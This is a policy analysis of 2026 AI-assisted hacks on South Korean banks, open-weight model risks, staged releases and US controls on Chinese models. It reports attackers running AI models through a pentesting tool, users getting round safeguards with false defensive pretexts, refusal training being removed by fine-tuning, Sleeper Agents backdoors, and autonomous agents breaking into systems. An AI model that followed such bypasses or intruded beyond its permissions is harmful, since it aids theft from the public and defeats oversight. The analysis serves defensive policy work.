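Between late September and early October 2026, attackers stole customer data from several South Korean financial companies. The House committees call the episode "an early warning". Seven companies had reported leaks by 5 October, including Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, three of the country's largest banks. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reports that more than 67,000 people were affected. About 25,000 were customers of Shinhan and 40,000 of Yegaram Savings Bank. Kookmin reported 119 people affected and Hana 89.

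The stolen records included names, contact details, resident registration numbers, incomes and loan limits. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the national regulator, said there was no sign that anyone had taken data that could be used directly for unauthorised payments, but warned of fraud by phone and text message. Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 3%, or 20 trillion won, in the first 11 days of October, according to The Korea Times' *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (2026). The breaches may not explain the whole fall.

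The best evidence that the attacker used AI comes from CrowdStrike, which published its investigation on 7 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that the firm traced all the attacks to one internet address. The server there was running ARTEX, a Chinese-made program that uses AI models to test networks for weaknesses, and the attacker had left a folder on it open to view. A document in the folder led CrowdStrike to a second server, in Hong Kong, which held ARTEX's settings and records of AI sessions. ARTEX relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

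These files are good evidence that the attacker had the models and used them during the campaign, but weaker evidence of how much the models contributed. The attackers repeatedly probed systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents instead of the banks' core networks. Korean reports name credential stuffing, or trying passwords stolen from one service on many others, as a likely technique. Criminals did this with simple programs long before language models. Lim Jong-in, an information-security professor at Korea University, thinks AI use was "highly likely" because human hackers would have needed weeks or months to plan and carry out attacks on this scale. His argument is reasonable, but speed alone doesn't distinguish a language model from a well-organised gang. President Lee Jae-myung told his cabinet on 6 October that there were signs of AI use in some of the attacks, but the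 authorities had not definitively established that AI carried them out, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*.

The role of open weights is even less certain, because CrowdStrike's findings, as Infosecurity Magazine reports them, don't show whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model from downloaded weights or paid for it as a service. If he paid, DeepSeek or another provider could have noticed the attacks and closed his account, as the developer of a closed model could. The breaches would then be evidence of weak monitoring by a provider, and open weights would have made little difference.

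American products were also involved. *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (The Business Times, 2026) notes that ARTEX has no model of its own and can connect to ChatGPT and Claude as well as DeepSeek. CrowdStrike reported that the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. Because the attacker had used Claude Code with other companies' models, it isn't certain which model answered each request.

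The breaches also don't show that the Chinese government was involved. CrowdStrike thinks, with moderate confidence, that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but it has not linked the campaign to any known group. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim warned against blaming China just because the attacker used a Chinese tool, since anyone can download and modify one.

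### The same models in defence

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after a break-in at the company is better evidence that open weights are useful than the Korean case is that they are dangerous. The outcome depended on having the weights, because the closed models had refused to help. But this is one episode, reported by the company itself.

Independent tests suggest that other defenders could get similar help. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that a defender who runs the model privately has to provide the access controls and monitoring that a closed model's developer would normally supply.

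Anthropic accepts that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. How much they help depends on the defender's resources. After the Korean breaches, Woori Bank could use an AI tool from the Korean firm Theori to look for weaknesses by attacking its own systems, and KB Kookmin planned to raise its security budget from 86.1 billion won to more than 100 billion. A small savings bank may have nobody who can run such tests or act on the results. Because an attacker needs to find only one neglected system among all those a defender has to maintain, giving both sides the same model probably favours the attacker until the weaker organisations catch up.

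### Biological misuse

The evidence on biology is much thinner. When CAISI tested models on a private set of sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered fewer than other Chinese models, but far more than the American models did, and in greater detail. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. It also found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

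CAISI's test measured whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A confident wrong answer would count against the model's safeguards, though it might hinder someone trying to make a weapon. Even a correct answer may add little to what is in textbooks, and someone who has it still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The results show that GLM-5.2's safeguards in biology are weaker than American ones, but not how much the model would help someone start an epidemic.

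### How people in China rate the risks

Chinese institutions had already acknowledged the risk of misuse in the governance framework of September 2025 and the Shanghai AI Lab's tests. Z.ai's warning about GLM-5.3 is more striking, because a company that depends on selling its models said publicly that one of them could be dangerous. The warning was also good advertising, since it implied that the model was among the best at security work.

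Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the downloaded weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, who nevertheless thought the release showed that Chinese risk management for open models was "becoming more sophisticated".

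Z.ai also sees a danger in keeping such models closed. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies should not control them. The argument serves Z.ai's business, but Hugging Face's experience gives it some support. It is stronger for Chinese defenders, because Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. An official in Beijing could therefore agree with CAISI about what GLM-5.3 can do and still think China is safer with the weights public.

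### How evenly the danger falls

China and the United States share some of the danger. People in both countries use much of the same software, so an exploit for a web browser or a wireless driver works in either place. A criminal looking for money can attack whichever company is least protected. The known victims of the Korean campaign were in neither country, which suggests that governments outside the talks have at least as much reason to care about these models.

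The United States is better prepared than China because it has the stronger closed models and can give trusted defenders early access to them. China has less access to those models, so its defenders depend more on open models, which also help attackers. An open release probably helps a Chinese security team more than an American one that already has a better model, but the Chinese team has less warning of what the next generation of attack tools can do.

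Each government also fears the other's hackers, and here their interests conflict. Better safeguards on a published model would do little to restrain a Chinese intelligence agency, which could presumably get help directly from a Chinese developer. They also wouldn't reassure Beijing about what American agencies might do with closed American models. The two governments share the danger of accidents and of misuse by criminals and terrorists. Closed models can cause accidents too. According to The Business Times, Australia said in September that an autonomous OpenAI agent had broken into a government health statistics portal in June.

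A biological attack would probably threaten both countries more evenly than a cyberattack, because a contagious disease can spread across borders and a lead in AI would make neither population immune. But the evidence that released models could help someone carry out a biological attack is much weaker than the evidence that they could help with hacking. Cyber misuse therefore gives the two governments more to test now, although they would have to discuss it without revealing the weaknesses each might want to exploit in the other.

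## What can still be governed once weights are public

Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't monitor or ban people who run it on their own hardware. Z.ai had much more control over GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026, when the model existed only on the company's servers. The table covers an open-weight model from training to everyday use. Most of the developer's control ends at publication, which comes between the staged release and the licence.

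| Step | Who can act | What they can achieve | Room for a US–China arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Leave out dangerous knowledge or skills | Some: sharing methods, though neither side can check the data |
| Testing before release | The developer and any testers it admits | Find dangers while there is still time to hold the model back | Good: common tests and an agreed response to bad results |
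| Staged release | The developer | Give defenders a head start and ban abusive users | Good: advance notice and time to fix software |
| Licence | The developer, through the courts | Bind large companies that obey the law | Little |
| Hosting sites and clouds | Platforms, cloud companies and their governments | Slow the spread of a model and watch large users | Some: exchanging reports of abuse |
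| Private and modified copies | Whoever has the copy | Almost nothing, for anyone else | None |
| Defence | Software makers and their users | Fix the flaws that models can exploit | Good: reporting flaws to whoever can fix them |

### What goes into the model

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, so users can easily train the refusals away. To keep that knowledge out, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). They then attacked the models as a misuser would, by training them further on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added after the main training had generally failed within a few dozen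 steps. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

The method has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or let the model search for it. GLM-5.3 is also more than 100 times the size of the models in the experiment. In a separate 2025 Anthropic experiment, filtering reduced a model's above-chance score on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by only about a third.

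Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking. Developers want models that can repair memory errors in a browser, and that takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. GLM-5.3 also gained its new skill through practice. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, in which a developer trains an existing base model on tasks, and adds that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise finding vulnerabilities, so the gain can't have been a complete surprise. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that the company wanted a model that could find flaws and got one that was also much better at exploiting them.

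A developer could leave such exercises out, though this would make the model somewhat less useful to defenders. Filtering the data would be more expensive for Z.ai, since GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and the company would have to train a new one. American and Chinese researchers could compare filtering methods without exchanging models, although a detailed list of what to remove is also a guide to what is dangerous. They could test whether a finished model seems to lack the knowledge, but they could not confirm what its developer had removed.

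### Testing while the weights are private

Attackers can train a model further once its weights are public. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers used further training to try to make them as capable as possible at biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, they may have been slightly more capable than the open models already available. This is the right kind of test for a model that anyone will be able to modify, but the result depends on the researchers' skill at this training, and a later attacker may have better methods.

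Outsiders can also test a model through the developer's service before its weights are public. UK AISI and CAISI did so with Kimi K3, but Moonshot did not have to act on their results. The hosting set-up limited the testers to a small set of tests, and they based their overall estimate of K3's cyber ability on just one.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days later. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after the weights came out. At that pace, two weeks before release would not be enough for a government to test a model thoroughly and for the developer to fix the problems found. An American and a Chinese institute could save time by agreeing on the tests in advance and dividing them. They would also need to agree on which results should delay release, since otherwise they would only be describing a danger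 that could not be reversed once the weights were public.

### GLM-5.3 before its weights were public

Z.ai planned to use the two weeks after GLM-5.3's launch on 14 August to complete security assessments and strengthen safeguards. Baptista and Chen report that a small group of launch partners would get access first and that Z.ai would expand the group "through a consistent and responsible process". A "trusted access" programme would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users.

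Reports differ on how restricted the model was in the meantime. Axios reports that only selected security partners had access. But noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an analysis by an Italian technology company, found on 18 August that the model was available through Z.ai's API, and DeepLearning.AI lists prices for the API and for subscriptions. Z.ai probably let ordinary customers use the model but kept the sensitive functions for its partners.

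The public accounts mention no regulator or outside body that could have stopped the release, so the decision seems to have been Z.ai's alone. Z.ai announced the timetable before completing the assessments, so it probably did not expect them to change the decision. According to noze's later article *GLM-5.3*, the weights appeared on 25 August, three days early.

The model card lists scores for coding, cyber and general ability but no results from the security assessments. It doesn't identify the partners, describe what they tried, list the safeguards that Z.ai changed, or specify what result would have prolonged the delay. Its cyber scores are the same as those Z.ai announced at launch. Z.ai may have strengthened only the filters on its own service, or it may have changed the weights without repeating the tests, in which case the scores would come from a slightly different model than the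 one people can download.

Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the published model, Axios reports. It therefore cannot limit access to the functions it had reserved for verified users, unless it removed them from the weights. CAISI rated the published model's cyber ability highly, which suggests that Z.ai removed little.

The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash seems to have come out before the full model. DeepLearning.AI reported that its weights were already public while the full model's were still to come. Flash built a working Chrome exploit cheaply in Anthropic's tests. By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. Delaying the release of only the largest model may therefore miss the one that most people use.

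### Brockman's response and the case for delay

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded in *The Defender's Window* within days of the launch. He wrote that OpenAI had begun earlier in the year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, so that they could find flaws before attackers did, but that open-weight models a few months behind were now shortening that head start. He expected the release planned for the end of August to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

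Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* quotes his proposed remedy, which was for organisations to "fundamentally uplevel their cybersecurity practices with unprecedented speed". OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes two advantages for defenders: they can let AI agents examine their own code directly, and they can use the best closed models before attackers have open ones of similar ability. The first advantage disappears for open-source software, because attackers can read the code too. The second depends on who gets access to the closed models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two tiers for approved defenders, one offering general models with adjusted safeguards and the other offering specialised cyber models.

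Brockman's warning also promotes OpenAI's products, and it came weeks after the company's own agents had broken into Hugging Face. DeepLearning.AI suggested that the threat might be exaggerated, since Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution in the joint British and American tests. But K3 was weaker than GLM-5.3, and the September tests of GLM-5.3 support Brockman's view more than DeepLearning.AI's.

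Delaying publication gives the developer time to watch for attacks, ban users and correct mistakes while the model runs only on its own servers. Defenders also know roughly when attackers will get the weights. A two-week wait is a small burden compared with the months-long restrictions some American companies place on their strongest cyber models.

Defenders' main objection is that restricted access favours well-connected organisations. Z.ai argues that small security teams need such tools too, but that is a stronger argument for a wide early-access programme than for immediate publication, since these teams could use the model through Z.ai's service during the delay.

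A stronger objection is that two weeks is too short. On 18 August, Z.ai's public register of vulnerabilities listed 2,436 findings, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. According to noze, only 53 had been made public and the other 2,383 were under embargo, usually to give the software's maintainers time to fix them. Some may already have been fixed, but anyone who downloaded the weights a week later could start looking for the rest with a model similar to those that had helped find them. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days to fix them. A delay tied to how many serious flaws had been fixed would protect users better than a date chosen in advance.

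Other developers could undo the benefit of a longer delay by publishing a similar model first. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could help prevent this. If both asked developers to give notice before releasing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model, and to wait while software maintainers fixed the most serious flaws, no company would lose much by waiting. Developers in other countries could still publish, but American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest models.

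### What Chinese developers have promised

In May 2024, two years before GLM-5.3, Z.ai made a more demanding promise. Under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, it joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at an international summit in Seoul. The companies agreed to publish frameworks defining the thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025, and Z.ai did not publish one in time. If it had defined a threshold for cyberattacks, outsiders could have judged whether GLM-5.3 crossed it.

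In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies signed domestic commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. These included testing their models by attacking them and being open about the models' limitations. China's internet regulator also urged open-model developers in 2025 to strengthen their assessments of security flaws, as Loke and Casper note in The Wire China.

Such general promises are hard to enforce because they are hard to break. Tests of the released models give a better idea of what the companies do. GLM-5.2 refused most plainly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but none of SaferAI's offensive cyber tasks. SaferAI couldn't complete the cyber test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently, The Next Web reports.

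Z.ai handled GLM-5.3 more carefully, publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying the release of the weights. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had done this before. The safeguards in the published model seem to have at least some effect. A Hugging Face user, GrizzlyBear5678, complained in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion* that the model was too cautious. One complaint is weak evidence, and Anthropic claims to have bypassed the safeguards most of the time with simple techniques. Both accounts could be right, since safeguards can annoy honest users without stopping someone who knows how to phrase a request.

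### What outsiders can check

Published weights make it easy to check that two people have the same model. Hugging Face gives each version of a repository an identifier that works like the file fingerprints DoorDash checks. The repository record for *GLM-5.3* shows that the files last changed on 4 September, after publication, though the change may have affected only the documentation. A tester who records the identifier can show exactly which version produced a result. The identifier can't show that Z.ai's own service runs the same version, or that the launch partners tested it.

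Outsiders can also repeat the developer's tests. Z.ai's model card describes the software around the model, its settings and the websites it could reach. From these notes, noze worked out that Z.ai had adjusted the "two-hour" limit on one exploit test for each model's speed, so the limit was not two hours of actual time. Someone concerned with real attacks could rerun the test with a limit measured in actual time. UK AISI also notes that some types of safety research, including some of its own, require access to the weights.

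Some things remain hidden even from a careful tester:

- **Training data.** Z.ai has not disclosed the data specific to GLM-5.3.
- **Hidden triggers.** In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.
- **Unreleased versions.** Z.ai could have a more capable model on its servers, or a copy of GLM-5.3 without the added refusals, and the published weights would reveal neither.

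### Licences, hosting sites and clouds

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 under its own licence, which is almost the same as the permissive MIT licence. According to noze, the main difference is a condition for companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition does not apply to products that build the model into specific features, or to services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

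A review might lead a large cloud company to monitor its customers for abuse. But smaller hosts don't need one, nor do hosts of Flash, which is under the ordinary MIT licence, and criminals are unlikely to comply with a licence anyway. An American cloud company may also refuse to let a Chinese company inspect its security. The two governments could make a refusal less likely by agreeing on what a host should do to detect attacks and letting an independent auditor check it, although Z.ai would have to accept the audit.

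Hosting sites can set their own conditions. Hugging Face lets publishers require users to request access before downloading a model, but Z.ai left that setting off. The site could also remove a model, which would at least make it harder to find.

Cloud companies have more control over large attacks, because running a big model quickly takes expensive chips. At one byte per weight, GLM-5.3's 753 billion weights would fill the memory of about six Nvidia H200s. A model of this size can still run slowly on less hardware. According to noze, one program runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory by fetching parts of the model from disk as needed. That might be enough for a patient criminal studying one target. An attacker who wanted hundreds of agents working at once would probably have to rent chips, and a cloud company could notice the activity or respond to a victim's report. American and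 Chinese cloud companies could exchange such reports without sharing anything about how to build a model.

### Modified copies and software repairs

Nobody can recall a copy on a private computer or repair its safeguards. Within days of GLM-5.3's release, other people had published compressed versions that need less memory, and Hugging Face later listed 37 of them. Most such versions are harmless and useful. An attacker can also get round safeguards without modifying the weights. Axios saw screenshots from hacker forums showing that some users had got GLM-5.2 to explain how to bypass its own limitations. Others got past them by claiming to want to protect their company from an attack. A platform can remove a copy advertised as free of safeguards, but it can't stop people from exchanging the file elsewhere.

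After publication, the most useful response is to fix the software that these models can attack. Z.ai has started an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected open-source projects and provide the model for defensive work. Their maintainers may become the bottleneck. In one research campaign that noze describes, an AI system produced 759 crashes in open-source software, and manual checking confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes. A maintainer who receives hundreds of automated reports may take longer to reach the important one, so the governments could help by paying people to check reports and write fixes.

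Sharing the flaws themselves would be harder. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. On a plain reading, a Chinese company may report a flaw in Linux to the developers of Linux but not to CAISI. American officials might also worry that a Chinese register of undisclosed flaws could help Chinese intelligence, and American agencies sometimes keep flaws secret for their own use. A workable arrangement would probably bypass both governments and have researchers report directly to the maintainers, whose fixes protect users in both countries.

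## How Washington has extended its controls from chips to models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using two AI models made by the American company Anthropic. It could do this because Anthropic kept the weights private and gave customers access only through a service. The government can't cut off access to a Chinese model whose weights are published, so it has relied on federal purchasing rules, blacklists and public warnings. Few of these measures affect a copy that someone has already downloaded.

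### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 days before the order. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) recounts that an Amazon researcher had found a way round Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and that Amazon's chief executive told the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a single company without a published rule. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States.

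Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no specific details of the security concern. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic replied that the same technique worked on models already on the market for months. If so, the order left some of the danger in place, although the newer models it covered were more capable.

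On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, and extended access to their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. According to the National Law Review, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards. Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions in the second half of July. OpenAI accepted a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6 without a public order. An AFP report in Dawn says the arrangement requires the government to approve every customer, while the National Law Review mentions only "certain customers".

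The department never published its letters in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. Acting without publication or interagency review let the government respond within days of learning about the problem, but left customers with no published standard for predicting which model it might restrict next.

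### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on two legal powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations let it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence agencies, but it knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner.

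To use either power, the department had to treat access to a model as an export. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable a question, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The department had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had it.

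It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology" under the regulations, which define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify such an item. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a federal court to strike the order down, arguing in part that it exceeds the government's authority.

The January 2025 licence requirement for closed models' weights had a firmer legal basis because the department published it as a rule. The National Law Review warned in July that officials could revive it without notice, but the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed the requirement. The department can still send individual letters like the one to Anthropic, though the legal argument for them is weaker.

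### Foreign users and the attraction of Chinese models

A few days after the order, President Macron of France warned at a G7 summit lunch that the United States would damage its own AI companies if it could "turn off the switch" overnight. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were present. That week, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which no government could withdraw from people who had downloaded it. One start-up founder told AFP that the episode was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative.

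The order probably made Chinese models more attractive abroad, but the usage figures can't show by how much. AFP reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of those months came before the order, and Chinese models had already taken a lasting lead there in March, largely because they were cheaper. Their share rose further in July, when Kimi K3 came out, so the increase may reflect a better product as well as fear of being cut off.

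### How US law treats a published model

The export regulations exempt most published technology and software, so an American company doesn't normally need a licence to send the public weights of Kimi K3 to a colleague in Berlin. According to Reddie, a practical reason for treating open-weight models differently from closed ones is that nobody can contain their distribution after publication.

The exemption covers published weights but not every model built from them. If a company trains Kimi further and keeps the new weights private, the department could try to restrict them as it restricted Fable.

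Export law also applies to what leaves a country, so it does not cover an American company downloading a Chinese model. To restrict such downloads, Washington needs other laws, such as those on government purchasing or dealings with foreign companies. The table shows the steps Washington had taken by early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Legal basis | Effect on a copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|
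| Removal of DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies | In force since July 2026 | Supply-chain law of 2018 | Agencies must remove it, and contractors can't use it for federal work |
| Earlier bans on DeepSeek by agencies and states | In force from early 2025 | Agency rules and governors' orders | Mostly limited to government devices and networks |
| Entity List: Z.ai and an Alibaba subsidiary | In force | Export regulations | None |
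| Entity List: DeepSeek | Approved by a panel in June 2026, then held back | Export regulations | None |
| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | Published in September 2026 | Not needed, because it is only advice | None |
| House committees' proposed bans | Not law | New legislation or agency rules | Removal from federal systems and sensitive infrastructure |
| Sanctions, or liability for companies that host the models | Reported as under consideration | Emergency powers or an executive order | Would depend on the wording |

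### DeepSeek's removal from federal agencies

The Department of Homeland Security's order on DeepSeek goes further than any other federal measure against a Chinese model. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products that use its models, and must remove both from their systems. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, the restrictions took effect when the department's secretary signed the order on 24 July, but the public did not learn of it until 19 October.

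The order relies on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under this law, a council of agencies uses secret and public information to examine whether a supplier endangers national security, then recommends what to do. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the intelligence director then decide for their own parts of the government. The first order under the law excluded Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company, from purchases by the intelligence agencies.

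Defence and intelligence systems fall outside the DeepSeek order, but the Pentagon's information-technology agency had begun blocking DeepSeek in January 2025. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from their devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York and Virginia introduced state bans within weeks. New York's ban covers DeepSeek's app on state-managed devices and networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

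An agency that runs DeepSeek-R1 on its own server has to remove it or obtain an exception. Contractors face a narrower restriction. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a law firm's guide to the Acronis order, explains that they may not supply an excluded product to the government or use one to carry out a federal contract. A software company could therefore keep its copy of R1 for private customers. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) confirms that the order does not ban use by private businesses or individuals.

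Homeland Security's reasons for excluding DeepSeek apply more to its online service than to its weights. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the department warned that accounts collect personal data and that prompts could send government information to servers in China. Neither happens when an agency runs the model itself. The department also said the models may contain malware, but the research it cited had found flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The exclusion may still be sensible because agencies can use other models, but this evidence would not justify banning DeepSeek's models for everyone else.

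The order will also be hard to apply to products that other companies have built "using DeepSeek implementations". A help-desk tool that sends questions to a DeepSeek model is easy to classify, but another company's model trained on R1's answers is harder, and the agency may not know how that company trained it.

Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That period, counted from 24 July, ended about four weeks before publication, so a software supplier might have learned of the order too late to ask an agency to request an exception for its product.

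Washington has used its purchasing power against an American developer too. In February 2026, the president told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A court temporarily blocked parts of those measures in March.

### The Entity List and the Pentagon's list

Z.ai is on the Entity List under its older name, Zhipu, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to obtain American chips but does not stop Americans from using its models. Amazon's cloud service began offering Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to all its customers in October, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper citing the company. A customer could still break export law by sending Z.ai controlled technical data, for instance in a request to the company's own service. Running the published weights on an American server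 avoids that risk.

Other Chinese developers have avoided the list so far. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek, the chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms in June, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. A listing would have affected DeepSeek's supplies and might have delayed its next model, but it would not have given officials control over V4 Pro or R1.

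On 23 November, the Commerce Department blacklisted seven South-East Asian entities, including Megaspeed and Alibaba's Singaporean subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions, citing a risk that they would divert advanced chips. Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* reports that the department gave no details of a violation by Apex, and that Alibaba denies one. The blacklisting is a chip control and doesn't restrict the use of Alibaba's Qwen models.

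The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies it believes support the Chinese military. Alibaba challenged its inclusion in June, and in late October a federal judge ruled in its favour and blocked some of the resulting restrictions. A July contracting memo from the Department of War (2026) had already cited an earlier order in the case. The ruling shows that a large Chinese company can successfully contest such measures in an American court, but it does not settle whether Alibaba's models are safe.

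### Warnings, recommendations and reported plans

In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. The advisory is not binding, and it focuses more on how these companies train their models than on the danger of running them.

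Action against distillation and controls on chips can affect later models, but not GLM-5.3, which people already have. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* cites a Reuters report that better defences against distillation had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, and that the November chip rule could delay it further. The Commerce Department has since given data centres that already provide computing covered by the rule until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

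The House committees want the federal ban to cover all Chinese models, not just DeepSeek's. Their 12 recommendations also include barring organisations from spending federal cybersecurity grants on these models and creating an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* notes that none of the recommendations has become law, and that the committees did not establish that Chinese models had caused a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information at any of the three companies they examined.

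One recommendation is to give American developers of open models lawful access to closed American models for training. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to dislike this because it would let domestic competitors legally distil their models. But it might make Chinese models less appealing than another warning would. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

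The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* summarises an Axios report that administration officials had discussed harsher steps, with sanctions on Chinese laboratories and an executive order that would make American companies hosting their models meet security requirements and accept liability. The Commerce Department had drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models by the summer of 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3's release and White House staff changes then strengthened the supporters of tighter restrictions.

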